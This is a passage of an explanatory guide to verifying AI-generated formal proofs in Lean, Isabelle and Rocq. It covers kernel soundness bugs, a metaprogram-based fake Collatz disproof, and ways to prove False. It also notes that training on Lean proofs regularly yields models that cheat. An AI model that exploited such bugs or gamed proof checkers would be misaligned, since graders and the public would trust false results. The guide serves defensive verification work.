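With `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda and three other kernels that now come with Lean: lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, some bugs in the official kernel survive the export, so they affect comparator too unless an external checker also runs. The external checkers need to be up to date. In the case described in de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel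 Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

`lake check` checks that the proofs in a project are valid but does not compare the theorems with a trusted challenge file. Authors can therefore use it on their own work, where they control the statements. A grader who receives a project from someone else still needs comparator.

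### What the checks cost

Checking an ordinary submission takes little time. In October 2025 Böving ran comparator on a solution to an Erdős problem, with Mathlib already built. It took 20 seconds on one core of a desktop processor, including rechecking all of Mathlib. He thought this was acceptable for a final verdict but too slow for training an AI model, where he guessed that a check should take a second or less. Newer kernels can recheck a large library fairly quickly. Con-leche, for example, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

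Some submissions need a much larger machine, as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the same theorem, recalls on Xena that Anthropic asked him to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete all his files, but his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled successfully.

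The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. After compiling it, the reviewer ran the standard checking tool and asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which he read and found to define a convenience tactic. This check is a useful extra precaution when a project is too large to read, because an attack by metaprogram needs code that is neither a definition nor an ordinary proof. It is weaker evidence than a replay, since it depends on the agent finding every such line.

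Anthropic had already run its own checks. Its paper *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems and about 533,000 small supporting lemmas, that it uses only the three standard axioms, and that both comparator and nanoda accepted it. The statement was easy to check because Mathlib already contained one to compare it with. Buzzard's run was still worthwhile because the public no longer had to rely only on the company that had produced the proof.

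Few graders have access to a machine like that, but they can separate building from checking. Comparator doesn't need to rebuild the solution if the project arrives fully built, so a grader can rent a large machine for the build, treat it as untrusted, and run the comparison on a clean one. This also removes the need to trust the sandbox during the build. The exported proof still has to fit on the clean machine, and de Moura warns that the current approach will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people have proposed. The Lean FRO is working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

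### A checklist for graders

For an AI-written submission, a grader can work through these steps:

1. Write the challenge file in a trusted environment, or take the statement from a source that existed before the proof, and audit it.
2. Put the challenge, the configuration and the build settings where the submission cannot change them.
3. Choose the permitted axioms before looking at the submission. Use the three standard ones unless there is a specific reason to add another.
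4. Update the external checkers, and make sure that the exporter matches the project's version of Lean.
5. Start on a clean Linux machine where nobody has compiled the submission, and use an account without administrator rights.
6. Confirm that the configuration lists every theorem to be graded, then run `lake comparator --paranoid`.
7. Read the submitted answer wherever the challenge left a definition open.
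8. If the kernels disagree, withhold the pass and report the case to Lean's developers.
9. Publish the challenge file, the configuration and the version numbers with the verdict, so that others can repeat the run.

Like any check in Lean, a pass from this procedure depends on Lean's logic, the operating system and the hardware. According to Lean's manual, comparator must also work as designed, no single bug may affect all the kernels, and code must not be able to escape the sandbox. The sandbox is a practical concern because landrun, the sandboxing program comparator uses, has a known weakness that won't be fixed until Linux 7.1. In the meantime, Reservoir gives a longer command that guards against it.

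The remaining assumption is that the formal statement in the challenge file matches what the grader meant. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis tests this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement replaces the equation with a subtraction of natural numbers, which never goes below zero. Since 3 + 3 − 20 then equals 0, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and likewise for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernels in an online version of comparator correctly accepted the proof, because the statement in the file is true.

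## When the proof checker itself is wrong

The kernels correctly accepted the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, but a checker can also have bugs. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner recalls that for many years people found very few such bugs in Lean. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them in Lean and other proof assistants.

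### What a proof of False allows

Lean has a proposition named `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone who did obtain a proof of it could prove everything else, using this short and perfectly valid theorem:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

The theorem states that if `False` holds, then so does any proposition P. A proof that starts from an assumption has to cover every case in which the assumption could hold, such as the two cases of "A or B". `False` has no cases, so there is nothing to prove. If a bug lets someone supply an actual proof of `False` as `h`, the same line proves the Riemann hypothesis, its negation and 2 = 5. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to prove `False`.

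A soundness bug does not invalidate proofs that don't rely on it. Once the developers fix the bug, a grader can recheck old proofs with the new version, and any that relied on the bug should fail.

Which precautions help depends on whether the fault is in the logic or in the checker's code. If the logic allowed a contradiction, every correctly written checker would accept the bad proof, so running more of them would not help. Such a contradiction is unlikely in Lean, given the results described earlier that tie its logic to standard set theory. Some people still worried about nested inductive types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. Breitner thinks they exaggerated the danger. The theory always seemed plausible to him, but implementing it takes complicated bookkeeping, so programming mistakes are more likely there.

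A kernel bug is a programming mistake in which the program skips a check or applies a rule wrongly, even though the rules themselves are sound. A checker that someone else wrote from scratch may well avoid the mistake.

The fault can also lie in the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, or in the runtime, which manages memory and large numbers while a program runs. On kirancodes.me, *log who watches the watchers* describes an example involving lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing in April 2026 found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was in a part of the program that had no specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct. Any checker written in Lean also relies on that runtime.

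### The bugs of 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and some in external checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

The official kernel had a clean record until July. Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed on July 22. A metaprogram could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to fake a result. The bug did not affect comparator.

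The next bug did affect comparator. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no placeholder. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the main external checker, Chris Bailey's Rust program nanoda. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later.

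De Moura traces the false pass to two unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processes a nested inductive type, it builds a simpler helper type. Some types have parameters that none of their data mentions. The helper type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. The old version of nanoda did check these expressions, but it had a different bug. When a proof takes one component out of a structure, such as the first entry of a pair, it also names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. For one of the omitted parameters, the disproof supplied an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

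Lean's elaborator would have rejected the bad declaration, so the file used a metaprogram to send it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent such attacks. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's stored files directly or modify its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input however it arrives.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. By August 1 the search had led to six more fixes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three fixed soundness problems, one fixed a possible soundness problem, and two fixed bugs with no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six bugs could let a false proof past comparator, and only if the grader had not also turned on an external checker such as nanoda.

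That bug and another that became known in August both concerned how the kernel recognizes propositions. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, since only the existence of a proof matters. It must therefore prevent anyone from reading data out of a proof. Otherwise an attacker could store "yes" in one proof of a proposition and "no" in another. Because the two proofs count as equal, "yes" would equal "no", and `False` would follow. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* preserves a case in which the official kernel failed to recognize a proposition and allowed this.

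This attack worked only if certain expressions had the same hash, a number the kernel computes from an expression as a quick fingerprint. A related bug, recorded in the arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, also required matching hashes. It made the kernel generate a faulty rule for reasoning about a data type. Exporting the proof and rechecking it with the official kernel gave no protection, because the kernel generated the same faulty rule. Kernels that independently constructed the rule rejected the proof. Both bugs were already in version 4.28.0, five numbered releases before 4.33.0.

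In September Trail of Bits published the string-function bug described earlier, which the company found while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The bug was in compiled code, not in the kernel, so it could mislead only graders who permit native evaluation.

### Why a second checker helps

In July, Paulson questioned on Machine Logic whether independent checkers were worth having. He said he knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He would prefer a smaller kernel with less to go wrong.

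Independent checkers have done better since then. According to de Moura, nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's model found in the official kernel. But researchers found those bugs by looking for them, so although nanoda would have stopped the attacks, this doesn't show that it has ever stopped a false theorem that someone was relying on.

A second checker is most useful if its bugs are independent of the first one's. Suppose that in an average month an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding an exploitable bug in either of two checkers. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the assumption of independence matters:

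| Situation | Chance of a bug in both |
|---|---|
| The bugs are independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attackers find bugs mainly in months when a strong new AI model appears | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in five of the first checker's bugs is also in the second | About 1 in 480 |
| The second checker is out of date and has a published bug | 1 in 100 |

The first figure is 1 percent of 1 percent. For the second, suppose a strong new model appears in one month out of ten. In that month the attacker has a 10 percent chance of success against each checker, and in other months no chance. The average for each checker is still 1 percent, but the chance of finding bugs in both is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Checkers with unrelated code can still become vulnerable at the same time.

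The Collatz case may have been an example. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed only a week before the kernel bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

The third row describes checkers that share code or design. Lean4lean, an external checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its handling of inductive types was ported from the kernel. Running both checkers would have added little protection against the Collatz file.

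The problem in the last row is the easiest to avoid. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the Lean FRO tracks changes to it daily.

An attacker who finds a bug in each of two checkers may still fail, because the same proof has to pass both. In the Collatz case, the kernel bug made passing both unusually easy. The kernel completely ignored one spot in the proof, so the attacker could use that spot to exploit a bug in the other checker.

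### What the Lean Kernel Arena measures

The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including some written in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX, the typesetting language. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, so a checker that rejects valid proofs ranks above one that accepts an invalid one.

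The official kernel and nanoda each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is reassuring about known kinds of attack but less so about new ones, because some of the tests target bugs that somebody had already found. Errors can also recur across checkers. Six of the 36 checkers accepted the same invalid proof, although some of the six appear from their names to be versions of the same program.

A checker can also wrongly reject a valid proof. Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it rejected seven of the 150 valid ones, including a large one on the equations of fluid flow. So if one of several checkers rejects a submission, the cause may be a limitation of that checker rather than an error in the proof.

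### Checkers that come with a proof

A stronger safeguard is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Breitner first tried writing a checker that used set theory to justify every step each time it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

His next checker, con-leche, needs no such justification during a run, because a single proof covers everything it will ever accept. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean's logic, in which every type corresponds to a set and every expression to a member of the set for its type. A statement is a type, so a proof of it corresponds to a member of the statement's set, and `False` corresponds to the empty set. The proof shows that everything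 con-leche accepts fits such a model. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because the empty set would then have a member.

This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. It also addresses doubts about Lean's logic, as far as the theorem's assumptions allow.

One assumption is that the set theory used in the model is consistent. Further work cannot remove assumptions of this kind because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A grader who accepts ordinary mathematics will probably find it easy to accept, although this set theory is somewhat stronger than the standard one.

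The proof of con-leche's theorem also has to be correct, and the official Lean kernel checked it. This is partly circular, since con-leche was built because of bugs in that kernel. But a kernel bug would matter only if the proof relied on it, and other programs can recheck the proof. One of them, nanoda, accepts the export of con-leche included in the arena's tests.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and the two systems are very unlikely to have the same fault. Running both checkers gives good protection against compiler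 and runtime bugs, but much less against a mistake in the consistency proof, because con-ron's guarantee depends on the same proof.

The two verified checkers were ready in time for the Riemann hypothesis proof in November, and the community used both (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But they can't yet handle every proof. In the arena, each returned no verdict on six valid proofs, including one large library, and on three invalid ones. A grader should count such a result as neither a pass nor a fail.

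Lean4lean is the older attempt at a verified checker. When *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced it, it was the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. It could check all of Mathlib, taking 20 to 50 percent longer than the official checker. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it, but the proof that it is correct is still unfinished. In August the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

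In October de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. In December Breitner mentioned rumors that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it. The result will be valuable even though con-leche already exists. Lean4lean very closely follows the design of the official kernel, which most people use, so a proof about lean4lean would be more informative about that design.

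### A bet on whether a false proof will last

Two people who work on formal verification have bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it on the community's forum. The flaw must then take at least 48 hours to find. It can be a bug in Lean, broadly understood, or a subtle error in the formal statement.

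A specialist in formal methods and cybersecurity is betting that this will happen. AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because a program can score them. Such training regularly produces models that cheat, and the specialist sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. It is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its soundness bugs deliberately or discovered some when a model cheated during training. Attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips, so experience in security is also a reason for humility. The Collatz file is weak evidence for this side, because the specialist concedes that anyone who reviewed it could see that it was cheating, but is betting that a future fake will be much harder to recognize.

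The opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. They expect more soundness bugs, expect some model to exploit one, and worry about a small exploit hidden in a huge submission. The disagreement is about how long the deception could last once experts became suspicious.

The metaprogrammer's main argument is that an investigator can expose a fake by finding a single check that it fails. The bad declaration in the Collatz file got past the kernel, but writing it out as ordinary source code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Inspecting it in Lean's editor also causes an error. Investigators could automate such tests and run them on every declaration in a large project, which they can do safely on the exported proof. Metaprograms that interfere with Lean also have to call certain distinctive functions, which a text search can often find.

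These arguments are strong for kernel bugs, and the case has improved since the bet. The metaprogrammer was then still hoping for a verified Lean kernel, and now there are two. The arguments are much weaker for misformalization, which the metaprogrammer admits to largely leaving out. None of these tests would reveal a subtly wrong formal statement, so if the security specialist wins, the reason is more likely to be an error in the statement than a kernel bug.

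## A worked case: certifying the Riemann hypothesis proof in a day

The most famous theorem to go through these checks so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, defined as ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part above 1. A standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would keep the number of primes up to any given size as close as possible to its expected value.

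On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

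The note sketches the argument too briefly for anyone to referee. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one expert as saying, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on Xena to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-written one:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
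3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria. They published their verdict at 13:55 UTC on November 21, about 21 hours after Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, finished compiling the code.

### Is the statement right?

Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's main theorem uses it. The statement fits on one line of Lean and means that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

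Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this line long before anyone had a proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they defined the zeta function and stated the hypothesis in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statement by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part 1/2.

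The condition s ≠ 1 was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a problem with David Loeffler's first version of the statement, which lacked it. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 there. If this arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathlib contains a proof that the value is not 0, so the condition is redundant.

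The proof also made it possible to test Mathlib's definition of the zeta function by using it to derive Robin's inequality. The inequality says that for every whole number n above 5040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026) reports that combining Alpöge's theorem with existing formal work gave a Lean proof of the inequality. Since the inequality does not mention the zeta function, a reader can check its statement without trusting Mathlib's definition. If that definition had been wrong, the derivation would probably have failed.

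### Does the code compile?

Sutherland finished compiling all 175,187 modules at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, with no errors. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code next, according to the Quanta account summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). By the following day, dozens of people had reported success.

Their builds also produced the same exported proof file. This is better evidence than dozens of separate reports of a clean build, because a fault or tampering on one machine would probably have changed that machine's file. The export is 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Sutherland put it online with its hash, so anyone could confirm they had the same file and recheck the proof without compiling the source.

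### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` could still prove something else if the archive had changed a definition. Members of the community therefore wrote a separate challenge file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a similar mode of the verified checker con-leche. In both checks, the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

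The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that no file outside Lean's own core declares any axiom. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports on his page that he separately scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. Volunteers ran a text search and found no placeholders or code that bypasses the kernel.

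### Is the proof valid?

By the evening of November 20, four programs had accepted the proof. Sutherland's log gives these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's kernel | Every compiled module | Accepted at about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
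| lean4lean | Every compiled module | Accepted at about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, ordinary and paranoid versions | Full export | Still running |

No checker found an error, but two of these results need explanation. Lean4lean ran out of its default number of steps on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined to give a verdict because they did not support a kind of data type that the proof contains. The newer con-leche in the table does.

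The joint statement adds con-ron and several third-party checkers, written in different programming languages, to the list of those that accepted the export.

Repeating the work requires a large but ordinary computer. Sutherland estimates that a full comparator run on the exported files needs roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 GB of memory and takes under four minutes on 64 threads.

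### Why this case was favorable

The first question is often the hardest, but here it was nearly settled in advance because the archive depends directly only on Mathlib and the main theorem uses Mathlib's own statement. None of the 17 million new lines can change the theorem's meaning. Nobody could responsibly have certified the classification of finite simple groups in a day, however fast the kernels were, because its statement depends on thousands of lines of unvetted definitions.

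The lack of a paper also simplified the task. As Torres points out, nobody had to check whether the formal proof matched a written one, which is the difficulty with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The graders only had to read one statement, and machines checked the rest.

Fame also helped, because dozens of people gave their time and computing power to this proof, and an ordinary preprint is unlikely to attract that much help. A grader working alone could run the same checks on the public export, but would have less protection against a mistake in the setup.

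A second proof that appeared the same day shows how differently a prose proof is checked. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Readers would have to assess each reported problem, and even if no one had found any, that would not have shown that the proof was correct.

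### The generalized hypothesis

The joint statement certified only the Riemann hypothesis, as ScienceNet's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) noted. But Alpöge's archive contains four more main theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis in the archive's own notation, and the other three concern Dirichlet L-functions. These functions generalize the zeta function by multiplying the terms of its series by a repeating pattern of coefficients, called a character. They govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

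Mathlib already defined the functions, but the three statements about them were new, so someone had to read them. The first rules out zeros of an L-function with real part above 1/2, except at the point where some of these functions have no value. The other two require every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 to have real part 1/2. One covers all characters, and the other covers only the primitive ones, which do not come from a pattern with a shorter period.

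Artificial Wasteland shows that the word "strictly" matters. Some L-functions have infinitely many genuine zeros with real part exactly 0, and even the L-function of a primitive character can have a zero at s = 0, so the statements would have been false if they had included real part 0. The restriction matches the usual form of the hypothesis, which concerns only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1.

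Outside mathematicians also checked these theorems. Sutherland's comparison with con-leche covered all five statements, and nanoda had accepted the full export that contains their proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that he finished on his university's servers on November 21. He compiled every module, listed the axioms, replayed the proofs through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda, all without errors. He also explains why the formal statements match what number theorists mean by the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

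The qualification matters because mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of L-functions. The archive does not contain a proof for those.

### The 76,000-line version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter version of the proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

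The shorter proof made the full set of checks practical. By November 26, Rubinstein had compiled the compact edition and run `lake comparator --paranoid`. After five hours, comparator confirmed that all five theorems match the challenge file, and six kernels accepted the proof: the ordinary and paranoid versions of Lean's own, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The Waterloo computers do not allow comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran comparator without it. Sutherland's sandboxed runs on two other machines gave the same result.

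The five statements have the same text in both releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, so the names in that text could in principle mean different things. Sutherland compared the two builds and found that the top-level definitions agree but some lower-level ones differ. He says nobody on his side has formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled the same 32 theorems about the statements' conditions against both versions of Mathlib, and all passed. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the changes are harmless. Each release is a complete proof of the hypothesis as stated in its own version of Mathlib.

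### Objections raised that week

Claude helped grade its own work, because it had written con-leche and because Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. Huxiu raised this as an objection but answered that the verdict did not depend on any one tool, since nanoda and other independent checkers had agreed. Skeptics can also use the published export, scripts and logs to repeat the checks without Claude.

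A second complaint was that the communities had announced their verdict too early. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but Sutherland's run of that kernel on the export had not finished. It was still going on the morning of November 22, as were the kernel stages of the official comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. Maier explains that such runs take many hours on a proof this large. By then, Lean's kernel had replayed every compiled module, and comparator had accepted Robin's inequality, derived from the proof, in a full run. So the unfinished runs were a reason to wait for extra confirmation but not a sign of trouble. Four days later, the shorter version passed every stage.

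Sutherland had also run his first build and export outside a sandbox, so malicious code in the archive could in theory have tampered with the machine and changed the exported file. To check for this, volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same export.

The joint statement gives no version numbers or detailed logs for the tools, so it is hard to audit on its own. Sutherland's page supplies both for his runs, along with file hashes, and Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into. A grader who wants to repeat the work should start from those pages.

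Another technical worry was that tactics in the code, like the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, skip some of the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. Skipping them is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so the volunteers ran several independent kernels.

Nobody could completely rule out an unknown bug. The mathematician Elliot Glazer estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a flaw in Lean was responsible for the result. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". Six kernels later accepted the shorter version, which makes a bug even less likely.

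Some commentators were suspicious because the announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denied a commercial motive. The company's financial interest gave outsiders a good reason to check the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the kernels should accept it.

Passing the checks is also not enough to win the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for the problem. The institute's rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

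## Doing the same in Isabelle and Rocq

The mathematicians who certified the Riemann hypothesis proof relied on tools written for Lean. A grader who receives an Isabelle or Rocq file must answer the same questions, but with different commands that can miss different problems.

### How Isabelle protects a theorem

Isabelle's kernel is a program in ML, the language Milner designed for LCF. As in LCF, only the kernel can create theorems, which have the protected type `thm`. Two of its functions are enough to prove that any proposition `a` implies itself:

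```
val th1 = Thm.assume a             (* a, assuming a *)
val th2 = Thm.implies_intr a th1   (* a implies a, assuming nothing *)
```

A tactic that bypasses these functions and declares 2 = 5 to be a `thm` won't compile, because ML's type checker rejects it.

Each kernel function checks its inputs when a tactic calls it, so Isabelle can discard the steps as soon as it has the theorem. Isabelle's implementation manual describes an option that records a full proof term, which a separate program can check. But recording takes a lot of computing resources. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's lead developer, wrote in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations* (2019) that even the main library of HOL, Isabelle's standard logic, still caused problems for proof-term export.

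Without a stored proof, a grader can recheck an Isabelle theorem only by running the submission again. Isabelle files, unlike exported Lean proofs, can contain ML programs that run on the grader's machine, so every run needs a sandbox.

### Unfinished proofs, oracles and axioms in Isabelle

Isabelle's placeholder is `sorry`, as in Lean. The command `isabelle build`, which checks a whole project, normally refuses it because the option `quick_and_dirty` is off by default, but a submission can turn the option on in its own files. Makarius (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that a bug in the December 2025 release also let `sorry` through, by treating build commands as if a person had typed them interactively. The developers replaced that release in January 2026, and a grader should not use it.

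The command `thm_oracles`, followed by the theorem's name, is a more reliable check. An oracle is a function that produces theorems without proving them, for example by accepting an outside solver's answer. The kernel tags every theorem that depends on an oracle, directly or through other theorems, and `thm_oracles` lists these tags. `sorry` is an oracle and appears in the list as `skip_proof`. The proof method `eval`, Isabelle's version of native evaluation, also appears there. The grader should make sure `quick_and_dirty` is off before relying on the list, because when it is on, Isabelle skips some routine internal proofs and valid theorems can also carry the `skip_proof` tag.

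`thm_oracles` does not list added axioms, and a full list would be hard to use because Isabelle adds every ordinary definition to the logic as an axiom. The simplest approach is to search the submission for the command `axiomatization` and for ML code that calls `Thm.add_axiom`. Ordinary mathematics seldom needs added axioms, because Isabelle/HOL already includes classical logic and the axiom of choice.

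### Assumptions and the separate checker in Rocq

Rocq works more like Lean and stores a proof term for each theorem. The `Print` command, described in Coq's *Vernacular commands*, can display it.

Rocq's placeholder, `Admitted`, turns the unproved claim into an assumption. `Print Assumptions` lists everything a theorem takes for granted, including admitted lemmas and declared axioms. A grader can combine this command with a comparison against a trusted statement by using three files:

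```
(* Challenge.v, written by the grader *)
Definition goal : Prop :=
  forall P Q : Prop, P -> Q -> P /\ Q /\ P.

(* Submission.v *)
Theorem pqp : forall P Q : Prop, P -> Q -> P /\ Q /\ P.
Proof. intros P Q hP hQ. split. exact hP. split. exact hQ. exact hP. Qed.

(* Verdict.v, written by the grader *)
Require Challenge Submission.
Theorem verdict : Challenge.goal.
Proof. exact Submission.pqp. Qed.
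Print Assumptions verdict.
```

Rocq accepts `verdict` only if the submitted theorem proves the grader's statement. If the proof assumes nothing, the last line prints "Closed under the global context". The grader compiles `Challenge.v` first and on its own, so notation that the submission redefines cannot change what `goal` means. The same arrangement works in Isabelle.

Choosing which axioms to permit takes more thought in Rocq than in Lean. Rocq's basic logic does not include the rule that every statement is true or false, so libraries add this and other principles as they need them. Two axioms can each be consistent with that logic but contradict each other. For example, univalence implies that each one-to-one matching between the members of two types gives a proof that the types are equal. The type with members true and false matches itself in two ways, by leaving both members alone or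 by swapping them. Under another axiom, K, all proofs of the same equality are equal. With both axioms, the proofs from the two matchings are equal, so swapping is the same as leaving alone, and true equals false.

Rocq also lets authors switch off some of the kernel's safety checks. Boulier (2019), in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added commands that do this for three of them: that recursive functions terminate, that data types don't refer to themselves in a paradoxical way, and that no type contains itself through the hierarchy of types. Without the first check, two lines are enough to prove anything:

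```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint loop (n : nat) : False := loop n.
```

According to its type, `loop` turns any number into a proof of `False`, but it calls itself forever and never returns one. `Print Assumptions` lists `loop` as assumed to be safe.

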